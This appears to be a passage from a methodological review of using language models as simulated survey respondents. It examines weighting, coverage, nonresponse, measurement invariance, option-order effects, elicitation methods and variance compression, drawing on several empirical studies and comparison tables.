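The file has too many people from the group that tends to answer no, which lowers the estimate by 8 points. The model also overstates yes answers in both groups, which raises it by 10. If the researcher weights the personas to the correct 50/50 mix, the composition error disappears, but the estimate becomes 60 percent (0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 80) and its total error grows from 2 points to 10.

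This happens because weighting changes how much each simulated respondent counts, not what the respondent answers. Weighting a human poll relies on the people who answered resembling those in the same group who didn't, while weighting a silicon sample relies on the model answering as the group would. If the model doesn't, a more representative mix can move the estimate closer to the true value or further from it. The unweighted 52 percent was close by luck because its errors cancelled, and on the next question they might add up. A researcher can only tell whether they cancel or add up by comparing simulated answers with human ones group by group.

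The formula in the previous section multiplied the difference in shares by the real answers, while Hou and Wang's multiplies it by the simulated ones. Both give the same numbers here because the model is wrong by the same amount in both groups. They differ in the example of the young and the old, where the earlier formula gave +2 points for composition and −1 for response, and Hou and Wang's gives +1 and 0. Their version is more useful for deciding whether to weight, because its response error is the error that remains after the mix of groups is corrected. Hou and Wang ask researchers to state which version they use.

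Weighting can also leave some composition error. Pollsters often use raking, which adjusts the data to match one total at a time, such as the share of women and then the share of each age group. Raking reduced Song and Hong's ceiling from 1.81 to 0.73 points, and weighting each of the 204 groups separately reduced it to zero. But raking the same personas by sex and by occupation would leave women too common among machine operators, because it corrects the totals while keeping most of the relationship between sex and occupation, so a survey on working conditions could still be off.

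*Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (Kim and Cho, 2026) shows how large the response error can be when the mix of personas is close to right. Kim and Cho drew about 8,000 personas from NVIDIA's Korean file for each of two models, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and LG's K-EXAONE. Each persona answered eight yes-or-no questions about digital services, such as streaming, messaging apps and generative AI. They weighted the results to match the sex and age mix of the Korea Media Panel Survey, a national survey that interviewed 8,693 people in 2024. The average error was 17.0 points for Gemini and 13.8 for EXAONE, while the survey's standard error was below 1 point on every question.

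If the models had answered correctly for each of Song and Hong's 204 groups, an imperfect mix of those groups could have shifted any result by at most 1.81 points, even without weighting. Most of the 14 to 17 points must therefore have another cause. The flawed occupations may explain a little of the rest, but the models' answers are a far more likely source.

Some of what looked like response error was coverage error. NVIDIA's personas start at age 19, but the survey's youngest group in this comparison was aged 10 to 19, so Kim and Cho were comparing 19-year-old personas with a group that included schoolchildren. When they used only the survey's 75 respondents aged 19, the error for this group fell from 22.7 to 12.6 points for Gemini and from 16.1 to 11.9 for EXAONE.

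### People the model does not produce

Coverage error can remain even when the persona file includes the right people, because the model may never produce some kinds of respondents. Suppose a survey has two questions, and half the public answers yes to both while the other half answers no to both. Suppose also that in a silicon sample, half the respondents answer yes then no, and the other half answer no then yes. Each question gets 50 percent yes in both the real survey and the simulation, but no simulated respondent gives the same pair of answers as any real one.

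Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, propose a measure for this problem, the respondent coverage gap. It treats each person's complete set of answers as a point and works as follows:

1. For each human respondent, find the simulated respondent with the most similar answers and record the distance between them. The distance is the average difference across all questions.
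2. Take the 95th percentile of these distances, which shows how far the least well covered people are from anyone simulated while ignoring the most extreme cases.
3. Do the same among the humans, measuring each person's distance to the nearest other human.
4. Divide the first figure by the second.

respondent coverage gap = D(human to nearest simulated respondent) / D(human to nearest other human)

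Here D is the 95th percentile. A value of 1 means the silicon sample covers people as well as another human sample of the same size would. Kumagae and Kaneko checked this by replacing the simulated respondents with a second group of real ones, and got 1.00.

They applied the measure to 100 questions from the US part of the World Values Survey and 100 from the 2024 American National Election Studies. They formed groups of people who shared up to eight traits, such as women aged 30 to 39, and kept only groups with at least 100 real members. Each of six models then simulated 100 respondents per group, answering one question at a time with up to three of the respondent's earlier answers in the prompt. This took about 13 million requests per model.

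Three simple statistical generators, built from the human answers in each group, serve as comparisons. The first draws each answer at random from those the group gave to that question, ignoring links between questions. The second assumes that each group contains two types of people who tend to answer differently. The third, a Gaussian copula, also reproduces how strongly the answers to each pair of questions are correlated.

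| Source of the respondents | World Values Survey | Election Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Another human sample | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gaussian copula | 1.04 | 1.09 |
| Two types of people | 1.11 | 1.14 |
| Each answer drawn independently | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Six language models | 1.20 to 1.28 | 1.28 to 1.37 |
| Six models after correcting each question's totals | 1.13 to 1.15 | 1.18 to 1.23 |

All six models did worse than the statistical generator that ignores every link between questions. This comparison favors the statistical generators, because Kumagae and Kaneko fitted and tested them on the same people. A researcher who already had those people's answers would not need a simulation. The models also fell short in the comparison with another human sample, which does not have this problem.

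For the last row of the table, Kumagae and Kaneko adjusted the simulated answers until each question had the same totals as in the human data. This removed about 30 to 50 percent of the excess above 1, and the models then did better than the independent draws. They had done worse before because they got the totals wrong, which independent draws get right by design. The rest of the excess comes from how the models combine answers within one person. Correcting totals does not repair that, and neither does weighting, which only changes how much each simulated respondent counts.

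Kumagae and Kaneko also measured the distance in the other direction, from each simulated respondent to the nearest human, and found that the models fail in two ways. Gemma 4 12B, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Llama 3.3 70B produced respondents who were all fairly close to some real person but did not cover the less typical people. On the election survey, GPT-5.4 nano, Qwen3.5 9B and gpt-oss-20b produced some respondents who were unusually far from anyone in the human sample.

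Generating more respondents closes the gap slowly. With 10,000 simulated respondents per group instead of 100, the three models tested at that size still had gaps of 1.09 to 1.13 on the World Values Survey, while the independent draws reached 1.00. Kumagae and Kaneko estimate that the models would need roughly 500,000 to 700,000 respondents per group to reach 1.00. Random variation from small silicon samples is therefore a minor part of the problem.

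Giving the models the full history of a respondent's answers did lower the gap in all twelve combinations of model and survey. Gemini 3.1 Pro and the larger GPT-5.4 had slightly smaller gaps than the independent draws on the election survey. No model in any setting did as well as the copula. The evidence covers only US respondents and ready-made models, and personas built from long interviews might do better.

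Common checks on silicon samples miss this failure. One measure scores how well the links between questions match those in the human data, but only across groups. The independent draws scored 0.994 on it, while two halves of the human sample scored 0.995 against each other. Kumagae and Kaneko also proved that shuffling the answers to each question among the members of a group does not change the score, even though it destroys every individual's combination of answers.

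### People who write little

A plausible reason a model leaves some people out is that it learned from text, and some people write far more than others. Someone who posts every day counts many times in the training data, while someone who writes nothing appears only in what other people write about them. If this is the cause, the training text works like a faulty survey address list that no researcher can inspect.

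Evidence that models simulate underrepresented groups less accurately is mixed. Hou and Wang cite a 2024 comparison of survey answers in Egypt and the United States that found larger mismatches for these groups. The two open-weight models tested on the World Values Survey were also less accurate for them. Kim and Cho found that Gemini underestimated older Koreans' use of digital services, putting streaming among people in their sixties 64 points too low. In the 2025 survey, roughly 77 to 95 percent of streaming users in every age group watched short videos, while the simulated rates fell steeply with age. Many older Koreans may watch a lot online but write little there, in which case the model would have learned about them from what other people wrote.

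But Gemini's average error across the eight questions was smallest for people aged 70 and over, at 11.5 points, and reached 20.5 for people in their forties, who presumably write a lot. Perhaps the stereotype of the offline pensioner is closer to the truth at that age. None of these studies measured how much text each group had produced, so they can't separate a lack of text from other causes of error, such as stereotypes in the existing text.

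### Nonresponse when nobody can decline

In a human survey, nonresponse occurs when people turn down an invitation, and the pollster knows how many did so and often where they live. A silicon sample involves no invitations, so researchers who want to study how simulated answers could compensate for nonresponse have to create it. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) did this by taking datasets that pair human and simulated answers and hiding some of the human answers according to preset rules.

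The chance that an answer goes missing may depend only on known facts about the person, such as age, in which case weighting can correct for it. It may instead depend on the missing answer itself, as when people who dislike the government avoid a government survey, and weighting on known facts can't fully correct for that. Tests that use assumed rules for who refuses can show whether a correction works under those rules, but not which pattern real refusers follow.

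A simulation can inherit nonresponse bias even when a researcher draws its personas from a population register. Some personas may well match people who refuse every survey, and the model will answer for them. But the published poll results in its training text come from people who took part. If people who distrust institutions refuse surveys and also write less, the model has to infer their views from more trusting people of the same age and education. The simulated answers then contain nonresponse bias, but the simulation has no response rate to report.

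Unusable output is a simulated survey's form of nonresponse, and it can cluster in one group, as it did in the study of loneliness in Europe. Kim and Cho asked again up to three times whenever an answer had the wrong format, but in the 2025 run with EXAONE they still had to exclude 144 of 7,938 personas (1.8 percent). Of those, 45 were men in their forties, or 7.5 percent of that group. The missing answers are unknown, so they could shift the result for these men by up to 7.5 points on most questions.

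Hou and Wang recommend recording all failures and refusals before discarding incomplete output, which makes it possible to look for such clusters. The cause can be trivial. In the 2024 run, 236 of EXAONE's personas had no valid answers after three attempts, and Kim and Cho found that a length limit in their own software had cut the output short. When they raised the limit and reran these personas, all but three gave valid answers.

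## Errors in how the question is put and the answer recorded

Even if a persona file has exactly the right mix of people, the questionnaire can still introduce error. In late 2022 the EU Loneliness Survey asked Europeans how often they feel that they lack companionship, feel left out and feel isolated. They could answer each question with "hardly ever or never" (recorded as 1), "some of the time" (2) or "often" (3), and the three codes add up to a score from 3 to 9. *Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness* put the same three questions to simulated respondents.

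To do that, the team had to assume that a model's answers reflect loneliness the way people's answers do. It also had to order the options, write a sentence introducing the persona, and decide how to record the answer and what to do with output that was not a 1, 2 or 3. Errors can enter at each of these points.

### Whether the answers measure the concept

Nobody can observe loneliness directly, so researchers ask several questions about it and check whether the answers are related as they should be. Factor analysis, the usual method, describes a person's answer to each question as

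answer = intercept + loading × concept + noise

A question's loading is how strongly the answer rises with the concept, and its intercept is the answer expected from someone who scores zero on the concept. Measurement invariance means that each question has the same loading and intercept in both groups being compared. Suppose people in one country think it rude to complain about their friends. They would give lower answers to the companionship question than equally lonely people elsewhere, so a comparison of averages would understate their loneliness. Methodologists test for invariance in stages, checking whether the same questions belong together in both groups, then whether the loadings match, then whether the intercepts do. If the questions don't belong together in the same way, the scores are not comparable at all.

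Real and simulated respondents can serve as the two groups. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, tried this with a survey that Šarkauskaitė had run among 263 Lithuanian employees in spring 2020. The survey combined four questionnaires, on attitudes to change at work, engagement with that change, engagement with work in general, and the employee's own performance. Each has three parts, called subscales, and together they contain 68 questions. The researchers had 37 models answer in Lithuanian for 100 of the employees, using a profile of each employee with eleven facts such as age, role and sector.

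The researchers dropped the formal test of invariance because, with so few people, the factor models did not reliably reach a stable solution on the shorter subscales. They instead used a cruder check, which tests only whether the questions group together in the same way. It compares the simulated and human loadings with a congruence coefficient, where 1 means an identical pattern and researchers conventionally accept anything above 0.85. Because the software first lines up the factors that match best, even meaningless data can score high. The researchers shuffled the question labels 500 times to see what scores chance alone would give.

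| Questionnaire | Average congruence | Average after shuffling | Models that beat chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work performance | 0.83 | 0.37 | 30 of 37 |
| Work engagement | 0.86 | 0.76 | 27 of 37 |
| Engagement with change | 0.80 | 0.71 | 20 of 37 |
| Attitudes to change | 0.77 | 0.73 | 16 of 37 |

The models reproduced the structure of the performance questions well, since the seven that did not pass failed only because they had no stable solution. On attitudes to change, more than half of the models did no better than shuffled labels. The work engagement result is the most serious problem for anyone relying on the conventional 0.85 threshold, because the average is above it even though ten models were within the range of chance.

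The models also separated concepts less clearly than people did. In the simulated data, 67 percent of subscale pairs failed a standard test of whether they measure different things, compared with 33 percent in the human data. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė suspect that a model reduces a profile to a single positive or negative leaning, so that an employee who sounds hardworking gets good marks on everything, but they did not test this.

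Answers that agree too much make data look more reliable than it is. Cronbach's alpha, the usual measure of a questionnaire's reliability, rises when answers to related questions agree, and it was higher than the human value in 79 percent of the comparisons. A researcher who checked only alpha would prefer the simulated data to the real data. The excess agreement hurt predictions of employees' performance from their attitudes and engagement. A regression fitted to real people explained 28 percent of the variance in a separate group of real people. Regressions fitted to simulated people did worse on average than guessing the mean for everyone, although four of the 37 models matched the human result.

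These findings rest on one small sample, three-quarters women, collected around the first Covid lockdown, but the language test requires no human data. When the researchers gave the models the same profiles with the questionnaire in English, the average answer to a question moved by 0.26 points, about five times the difference between two runs in the same language. Studies that compare countries using translated prompts are also subject to this error.

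### Wording and the order of the options

People who read a list of options tend to choose from the top, and people who hear it tend to choose from the end. The usual explanation is that many respondents settle for an acceptable answer instead of looking for the best one, so readers stop early and listeners choose from what they heard last. The order of options also changes a language model's answers, even though the model processes the whole list and cannot get bored.

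Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested models on 25 questions from the American Community Survey, using the probability that each model gave to the letters A, B, C and so on. All the models favoured the option labelled A, even when the researchers moved that label to another position, whereas people tend to choose options near the top. After the team averaged over all possible orders to remove this bias, the models' answers were split almost evenly, whatever the question. Real Americans divide almost evenly on a question about their sex, while nearly all answer no when asked whether they gave birth in the past year, but the base models' adjusted answers hardly reflected the difference. As a result, the models seemed to "represent" whichever groups had the most evenly spread answers. Tjuatja and colleagues, working at the same time, also found that the models' response biases were mostly unlike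 people's.

That test covered models from GPT-2 to Llama 3. Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025), in *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses*, ran a similar test on nine other models, most of them newer, using 62 questions from the World Values Survey. They changed the questions in ten ways, such as adding typing errors, substituting synonyms, paraphrasing, reversing the order of the options and removing "don't know". Each model answered each version 25 times, which gave 167,400 simulated interviews. All nine models favoured the last option. At the extreme, Llama 3.1 8B chose one answer more than 20 times as often when that answer came last.

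Kreutner, Rupprecht and colleagues (2025), in *QSTN*, a paper on software for running such tests, list how often a model's answers stayed exactly the same after a change:

| Change to the question | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Options in reverse order | 69% | 50% | 8% |
| Refusal option removed | 76% | 73% | 39% |
| Question paraphrased | 55% | 66% | 16% |
| A character replaced at random | 68% | 52% | 32% |

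A typing error that a human reader would barely notice changed Llama 3.3 70B's answers to about half of the questions. The criterion is strict, though, because one different answer among 25 counts as a change. A model whose answers vary from run to run would often fail even if the question stayed the same. Smaller models vary more, and some of the 8 percent is probably noise. The prompts also contained no persona, so the test measures the models' default answers and gives little direct evidence of how a persona would change them.

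The bias was toward A in the older study and toward the last option in the newer one, perhaps because the studies used different models or extracted the answers differently. Either way, a researcher can't assume the direction of the bias and subtract it. Pollsters deal with order effects by showing different respondents different orders, and a simulation can do the same with little extra effort. This removes the dependence on one arbitrary order, but the answers may still be uninformative, as the older study shows.

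Models resemble people more closely in their use of middle options. Rupprecht and colleagues tested nine models, and eight chose the middle of an eleven-point scale more often than chance would predict. Adding a neutral option may therefore produce many neutral answers that reflect the scale rather than the persona.

A model's answer can also depend on which other questions are in the prompt. Kreutner and colleagues had ten models rate social groups from 0 to 100 for each of 7,530 participants in the American National Election Studies. When Llama 3.3 70B answered all sixteen rating questions in one prompt, its answers for population subgroups were about 8 percent closer to the human ones than when each question had its own prompt. The single prompt also took less than half the computing time. One of the smaller models, however, did best with separate prompts.

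### The sentence that introduces the persona

The loneliness study varied a detail that looks even less important, the wording of the persona instruction. The model was told to answer the survey as an adult living in a given country in one version, to take the perspective of such an adult in the second, and to complete the survey from that adult's perspective in the third. The questions, options and codes stayed the same.

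In the human survey, adults aged 18 to 34 were lonelier than those aged 65 or over in all four countries. The table gives the older group's average score minus the younger group's for two of the countries, so a negative number means the younger group is lonelier.

| Country and model | "Answer as" | "Take the perspective" | "Complete from the perspective" | Real people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden, GPT-5.6 Terra | −1.70 | +0.90 | −0.62 | −1.30 |
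| Sweden, Mistral Small 4 | −0.38 | −0.04 | +0.51 | −1.30 |
| Sweden, DeepSeek V4 Flash | −0.56 | −0.91 | −0.75 | −1.30 |
| Poland, GPT-5.6 Terra | +0.16 | +0.46 | +0.54 | −1.10 |
| Poland, Mistral Small 4 | +1.42 | +1.07 | +1.62 | −1.10 |
| Poland, DeepSeek V4 Flash | −0.28 | −1.02 | −0.58 | −1.10 |

For Sweden, a researcher using Terra would have reported that the young are much lonelier than the old with one opening sentence, and the reverse with another. The two results differ by 2.6 points on a scale from 3 to 9. Chance is not a plausible explanation, because each result rests on 50 scheduled answers per age group, a number the team chose to keep the random error of a combined estimate at or below 0.15 points.

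Consistent answers can also be wrong. In Poland, Mistral got the direction of the gap between age groups wrong under every opening. The loneliness study attributes most such errors to overestimated loneliness among older people. This fits a common stereotype, but the study's design can't show that the stereotype is the cause. DeepSeek got the direction right throughout, but it underestimated loneliness in both age groups, and these errors partly cancelled out in the gap. In a small additional test in France, with six answers per group, reversing the options changed Terra's gap from +0.50 to −1.67.

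The human figure also depends on the sample. The French gap was −1.00 in a sample recruited at random and −0.52 in a panel of online volunteers. But young people were lonelier in every country in both samples, so the choice of human sample would not have reversed the conclusion.

### Ways of taking the answer

Ahnert and colleagues sorted the common elicitation methods into three families. In the oldest, which the founding study used, the researcher reads the probability the model gives to the first word of each option. In the second, software restricts the model to the permitted answers or makes it state a percentage for every option. In the third, the model writes freely, and the same model then sorts the text into one of the options.

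The surveys covered vote choice in the United States in 2016 and in Germany in 2017 and 2025, and seven questions about social change from a US panel. On the three election surveys, forcing the model to give a permitted answer was more accurate than reading the probabilities, by 0.15 to 0.24 on a 0-to-1 score. On the panel questions there was no clear difference. Having the model reason first did not consistently help. The 2025 German election is a useful test because most of the models' training data predates it, so a model is unlikely to have repeated published results.

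The methods also differed in how much their answers changed when the team relabelled or reversed the options. For the larger models, agreement between the versions was 0.74 with a forced choice and 0.27 with first-word probabilities, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Some instability may be acceptable because a short persona can't determine a real person's vote, but variation caused by the labels A and B isn't evidence about voters.

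Asking for percentages gave the best match to the distribution of answers within subgroups, perhaps because models can describe a distribution better than they can sample from it. A silicon sample relies on each call to the model being like a random draw from the people who fit the persona. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, found that it is not. They asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, for a random whole number from 1 to 100, and it gave 42 in 78 percent of calls. When they told it to answer A 70 percent of the time and B 30 percent of the time, it answered A in all 200 calls.

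Raising the temperature does not solve this. The model gives every option a score, and the odds between the top two options are

odds = e^(gap between the scores ÷ temperature)

On some of the tasks the gap was over 14. A gap of 14 gives odds of e^7, or about 1,100 to 1, at a temperature of 2, the highest the provider allows. Odds of 70 to 30 would need a temperature of 14 ÷ ln(70/30), or about 17.

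Jang and colleagues trace much of the problem to post-training, which turns a base model that only continues text into an assistant that follows instructions. They measured the distance from the requested distribution on the scale that Song and Hong applied to the Korean personas, where 0 means a perfect match and 1 means no overlap. For OLMo 2, a family of open models whose developers released a version from every stage of training, the average distance rose from 0.24 for the base model to 0.32, 0.41 and 0.44 after successive rounds of post-training. In another family, Qwen2.5, extra training without instructions did not increase the distance, while instruction training increased it from 0.20 to 0.54. The base models were also poor at random draws, though better than the instruction-trained models.

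On real survey questions, a simulated respondent often gives the same answer every time. Researchers asked GPT-4o 20 questions from a US opinion panel under each of five personas, 50 times each. For 57 percent of the combinations of persona and question, all 50 answers were the same. Over 100 questions, the answers from samples of 100 personas were an average distance of 0.46 from the human distribution. The distance was 0.22 when the researchers instead asked the model once, without a persona, what percentage of the public would choose each option.

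Other studies mostly agree that models describe a population more accurately than they simulate it. In the loneliness study, the real age gap in Italy was −0.89, Terra's direct estimate was −0.85, and its simulated gap was +0.65. *BehaviorBench* (2026) reports the same pattern for most general-purpose models. The exceptions are models trained on behavioural data, such as Centaur-70B, which ranked second at simulating and last at describing.

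Unlike a silicon sample, a single estimate for the whole population has no individual rows, so a researcher can't run a regression on it or break it down by a variable that the prompt did not mention. It may also be little more than the model's recall of published polls. Asking for percentages separately for each persona, as Ahnert and colleagues did, keeps the rows. For researchers who need a single answer per persona, Jang and colleagues suggest varying the option order and question wording from call to call. This reduced the distance from the human answers by 21 percent, but the distance was still much larger than for the whole-population estimate.

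### Turning free text into a number

Some researchers let the simulated respondent answer in its own words instead of choosing from fixed options. A persona might say that evenings have been quiet since a sister moved away, and the researcher must then convert this answer to a 1, 2 or 3. One method, semantic similarity rating, compares the answer with a reference statement for each point on the scale. It relies on an embedding model, which turns texts into lists of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.

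Suppose the similarities to the three loneliness statements are 0.80, 0.86 and 0.84. Such values always lie close together, so the method first stretches them to run from 0 to 1, which gives 0, 1 and 0.67. It then converts them to probabilities:

probability of point *i* = e^(*s_i*/τ) ÷ Σ e^(*s_j*/τ)

Here *s* is the stretched similarity, and τ controls how concentrated the probabilities are. With τ = 0.2, the probabilities are about 1, 84 and 16 percent. The weighted average is 2.15, which rounds to 2.

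According to *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data*, the method's inventors tested it on 57 surveys about personal care products, with 9,300 human answers. The simulated distributions reached 90 percent of the agreement found when the same people answer twice. This is an impressive result for the distribution as a whole, but overestimates and underestimates for individuals can cancel out in it.

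The argument for the similarity method is that it avoids the circularity of a model rating its own text. In a preregistered test with 345 answers, the errors in a language model's ratings had a variance of 0.21, compared with 0.87 for the similarity method, and the model's ratings also leaned systematically in one direction. The study treats the small variance as a warning sign, but it could also mean that the model made smaller mistakes. The study's own comparison supports this second explanation, since the language models matched the intended rating in 83 to 87 percent of 69 test cases, and the similarity method in 65 to 77 percent.

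The specific objection to a model rating its own text looks weak. When GPT-4o rated text written by Claude, its errors were almost as compressed as Claude's own, so using a second model from another company is not much of a safeguard. The similarity method avoids a language model's judgement, but its results depend on who writes the reference statements. Everyday descriptions matched the intended rating 29 percentage points more often than formal survey phrases did. A sample of texts rated by people would be a better check on either method.

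### Refusals, "don't know" and unusable output

The simulated respondents in the loneliness study could choose "prefer not to say", as people in the real survey could. They did so five times in 5,400 interviews, or about 0.1 percent. In the human sample recruited at random, 28 of 1,748 people in the two age groups, or 1.6 percent, did not answer all three questions.

Researchers cause part of this difference themselves. Rupprecht and colleagues told the models that they had to pick one of the options, because otherwise they rarely gave a usable answer. Removing the "don't know" option hardly changed the answers of the largest models, but some smaller models moved towards the middle of the scale. People do something similar, so a neutral answer from someone with no opinion cannot be distinguished from a considered one.

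Discarding unusable output can bias the results. The loneliness study accepted only a bare list of codes and discarded even valid codes if they were wrapped in formatting marks. Several of the discarded answers described people who were not lonely, so removing them most likely made the simulated older people seem slightly lonelier. Other teams retry failed requests. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė resent each one with a stricter reminder and finished with 99.2 percent usable answers, not counting requests that failed for technical reasons. That figure can't be compared with one from a team that didn't retry.

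### Many defensible settings, many results

By this stage a researcher has chosen a model, a temperature, a persona, an option order, an elicitation method and a parsing rule, usually with no strong reason for any of them. Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, measured the effects of such choices. The human data came from 85 people who had completed two psychological scales, one on whether the world is just and the other on gut feelings towards Black and White Americans. Cummins simulated these people with nine models at several temperature or reasoning settings, with three amounts of demographic detail and three ways of grouping the questions, for a total of 252 combinations.

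The combinations differed widely in how well they ranked the participants, reproduced the spread of answers and recovered the correlation between the scales. Those that did well on one measure often did poorly on another. Cummins then used 66 alternative settings to rerun the third test of the founding study, which had compared the associations between people's answers. The correlation between the simulated and human patterns ranged from 0.23 to 0.84, so a researcher could have confirmed or rejected the original result depending on the setting.

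Psychologists know from human studies that researchers produce false findings when they try several analyses and report the best one. The problem is worse with simulated respondents because a human survey is too expensive to run 252 times, while a simulated one is not. If there is a benchmark survey, a team can pick the settings that match it, but the match may not carry over to the next question. Without a benchmark, the team can't tell from the simulated data which setting to trust.

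Some checks need very little human data. Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour (2026), in *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?*, had models rate how harmful 160 claims were to particular groups, answering as men, as women and as the average person. If the average person is a mixture of men and women, there must be a share *q* between 0 and 1 for which

average rating = *q* × men's rating + (1 − *q*) × women's rating

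If men rate a claim 2 and women rate it 4, the average across both groups cannot be 5. Only 12 of 96 combinations of model, topic and prompt produced an average between the two groups' ratings on at least 80 percent of the claims. Only 19 of the 96 were consistent with one fixed share of men across a topic.

The researchers also checked whether the models' ratings for men and women matched two expectations: both should agree that a statement like "a circle is round" is harmless, and they should differ on claims about abortion. None of the nine models met both. GPT-4.1 produced a difference on abortion but also a small one on the harmless statements, and one version of GPT-3.5 put women 3.4 points above men on abortion. Training the models on human ratings, or giving them examples, helped them reproduce the expected differences but did not improve the arithmetic.

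The arithmetic test is easy to fail when a model's averages for men and women are close, because the overall average must then fall within a narrow range. It also misses any error that moves both groups in the same direction. But the test is easy to run, and if a model fails it, the model's answers can't all describe the same population.

Reporting at least lets readers see which choices a team made. Ahnert and colleagues note that many papers do not properly describe how the answers were obtained. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) reproduces GUIDE-LLM, a reporting checklist for behavioural science. Researchers completing it state whether the model was the object of study, an evaluator or something that participants interacted with, and fill in the relevant items separately for each model. A checklist can't reveal settings that a team tried but didn't report. Only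 a plan registered before the results exist, or a report of every setting tried, can do that.

### Can simulated respondents find bad questions?

Survey teams test new questions on a small group before the main survey, and simulated respondents could make this much cheaper. The most careful trial so far, the Baltimore team's preregistered study *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions*, compared simulated answers to 22 new questions with those of 1,161 real residents.

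A team with limited space mostly needs to know which questions to keep, so the researchers looked at how well the simulation ranked the questions. A question is of little use if nearly everyone gives the same answer, and more useful if it separates groups. The table gives the correlation between the simulated and human rankings. For comparison, it also gives the correlation between the rankings from two random halves of the human sample, which shows how much of the human ranking is noise.

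| Ranking of the 22 questions by | Simulated against human | Half of the humans against the other half |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer | 0.71 | 0.98 |
| Variance of the answers | 0.31 | 0.92 |
| City against county residents | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Black against White residents | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| Full-time workers against unemployed people | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Conservatives against liberals | 0.08 | 0.35 |

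The simulated differences between city and county are very good, and two simple forecasts from the previous year's answers ranked the averages far worse, at 0.22 and 0.19. The result for conservatives and liberals is weak partly because the two groups differ little on questions about shops and windows. The failure in ranking variances is more serious, because a team would use that ranking to spot questions that everyone answers alike. The ranking improved to 0.44 when the researchers trained the model on the previous wave, which is possible only for surveys that already have one.

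Individual predictions could be far off. The model predicted that 64 percent of residents had opened a window in the past day, but 37.5 percent had. It also predicted that people walked a few times a week, when the typical answer was a few times a month.

The trial did not test whether simulated respondents can detect flawed wording, which is what many researchers mean by pretesting. For that, a model has to have trouble with the same wording that people do. The evidence so far is discouraging. Models change their answers after typing errors that people ignore. They can also overlook changes in meaning. Cummins cites a 2025 experiment in which Schröder and colleagues changed the meaning of moral scenarios by rewording them slightly. People changed their judgements, while the models gave almost the same ratings.

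## Subgroups: too little variety within them, too much difference between them

In the Baltimore trial, simulated respondents ranked questions fairly well by their average answer but poorly by how much people disagreed about them. Simulated surveys fail most regularly at reproducing disagreement. Their answers differ from one another less than human answers do, which researchers call variance compression. The term doesn't cover a second problem, which is that differences between groups tend to be too large. Simulated Republicans, for example, resemble one another too much, but they also tend to differ too much from simulated Democrats.

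### How a correct total can hide a wrong contrast

The law of total variance splits the spread of answers in a population into two parts:

variance of all answers = average variance within groups + variance between the group averages

On a yes-or-no question, a group in which a share *p* says yes has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*). Suppose a population consists of two equal groups, and 30 percent of one and 70 percent of the other favour a policy. Here are the real population and two invented simulations of it:

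| | Group A | Group B | Everyone | Variance within groups | Variance between groups | Total variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 30% | 70% | 50% | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| Simulation that ignores the groups | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Simulation that caricatures them | 10% | 90% | 50% | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.25 |

Both simulations match the overall support and total variance exactly, but both miss the difference between the groups by 40 points, one by erasing it and the other by doubling it. On a yes-or-no question, the total variance depends only on the overall percentage, so a researcher who has checked the percentage learns nothing more by checking the variance. On longer scales, checking the total variance will catch some errors, but it can't show whether the variation is divided correctly within and between groups.

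Eta squared (η²), the share of total variance that lies between groups, measures how far group membership determines the answer. It is 16 percent for the real people in the table, zero for the simulation that ignores the groups and 64 percent for the caricature. Most of the evidence suggests that language models produce caricatures.

### Fourteen thousand Europeans and their simulated copies

Suchecki and Florès measured this split in the most detail, using the 14,000 simulated Europeans described earlier, 500 from each of 28 countries. Each persona copied one real participant's country, nine facts about their life (such as age, education and health) and their ratings of 21 values (such as following rules or caring for nature). Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini then answered the same 15 questions as the participant, on subjects such as trust, immigration, authority, climate and religion.

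The researchers used the same regression to predict the real people's answers, then each model's answers, from the 31 facts. They always tested the regression on people who were not used to fit it. If each profile is treated as a small group, the variance the regression can predict corresponds to the variance between groups, and the rest corresponds to the variance within groups. The table sets the total variance of the human answers to 1 and averages over the 15 questions.

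| | Total variance | Explained by the persona | Not explained | Explained share of own variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 1.000 | 0.192 | 0.808 | 19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.872 | 0.617 | 0.255 | 70% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.615 | 0.468 | 0.147 | 73% |

People with the same profile disagree about most things, and this disagreement accounts for four-fifths of the variance in human answers. Gemini reproduces less than a third of that within-profile variance, and GPT-5-mini less than a fifth. But differences between profiles produce 3.2 times as much variation in Gemini's answers as in people's, and 2.4 times as much in GPT-5-mini's.

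Human answers contain noise that no persona could predict, such as a lower life-satisfaction rating from someone in a bad mood. Suchecki and Florès calculated how noisy the human answers would have to be for the gap to disappear. On the typical question, more than three-quarters of the variation between people would have to be noise. If 30 percent were noise, the persona would explain 27 percent of the remaining variance in human answers, compared with 88 percent of the variance in GPT-5-mini's answers after the same correction.

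Asking the model the same question again restores little of the missing variety. GPT-5-mini answered 15 questions three times each for 1,000 of the personas. The differences between its repeated answers had a variance of 0.098 on the same scale, or 12 percent of the human disagreement that the persona leaves unexplained.

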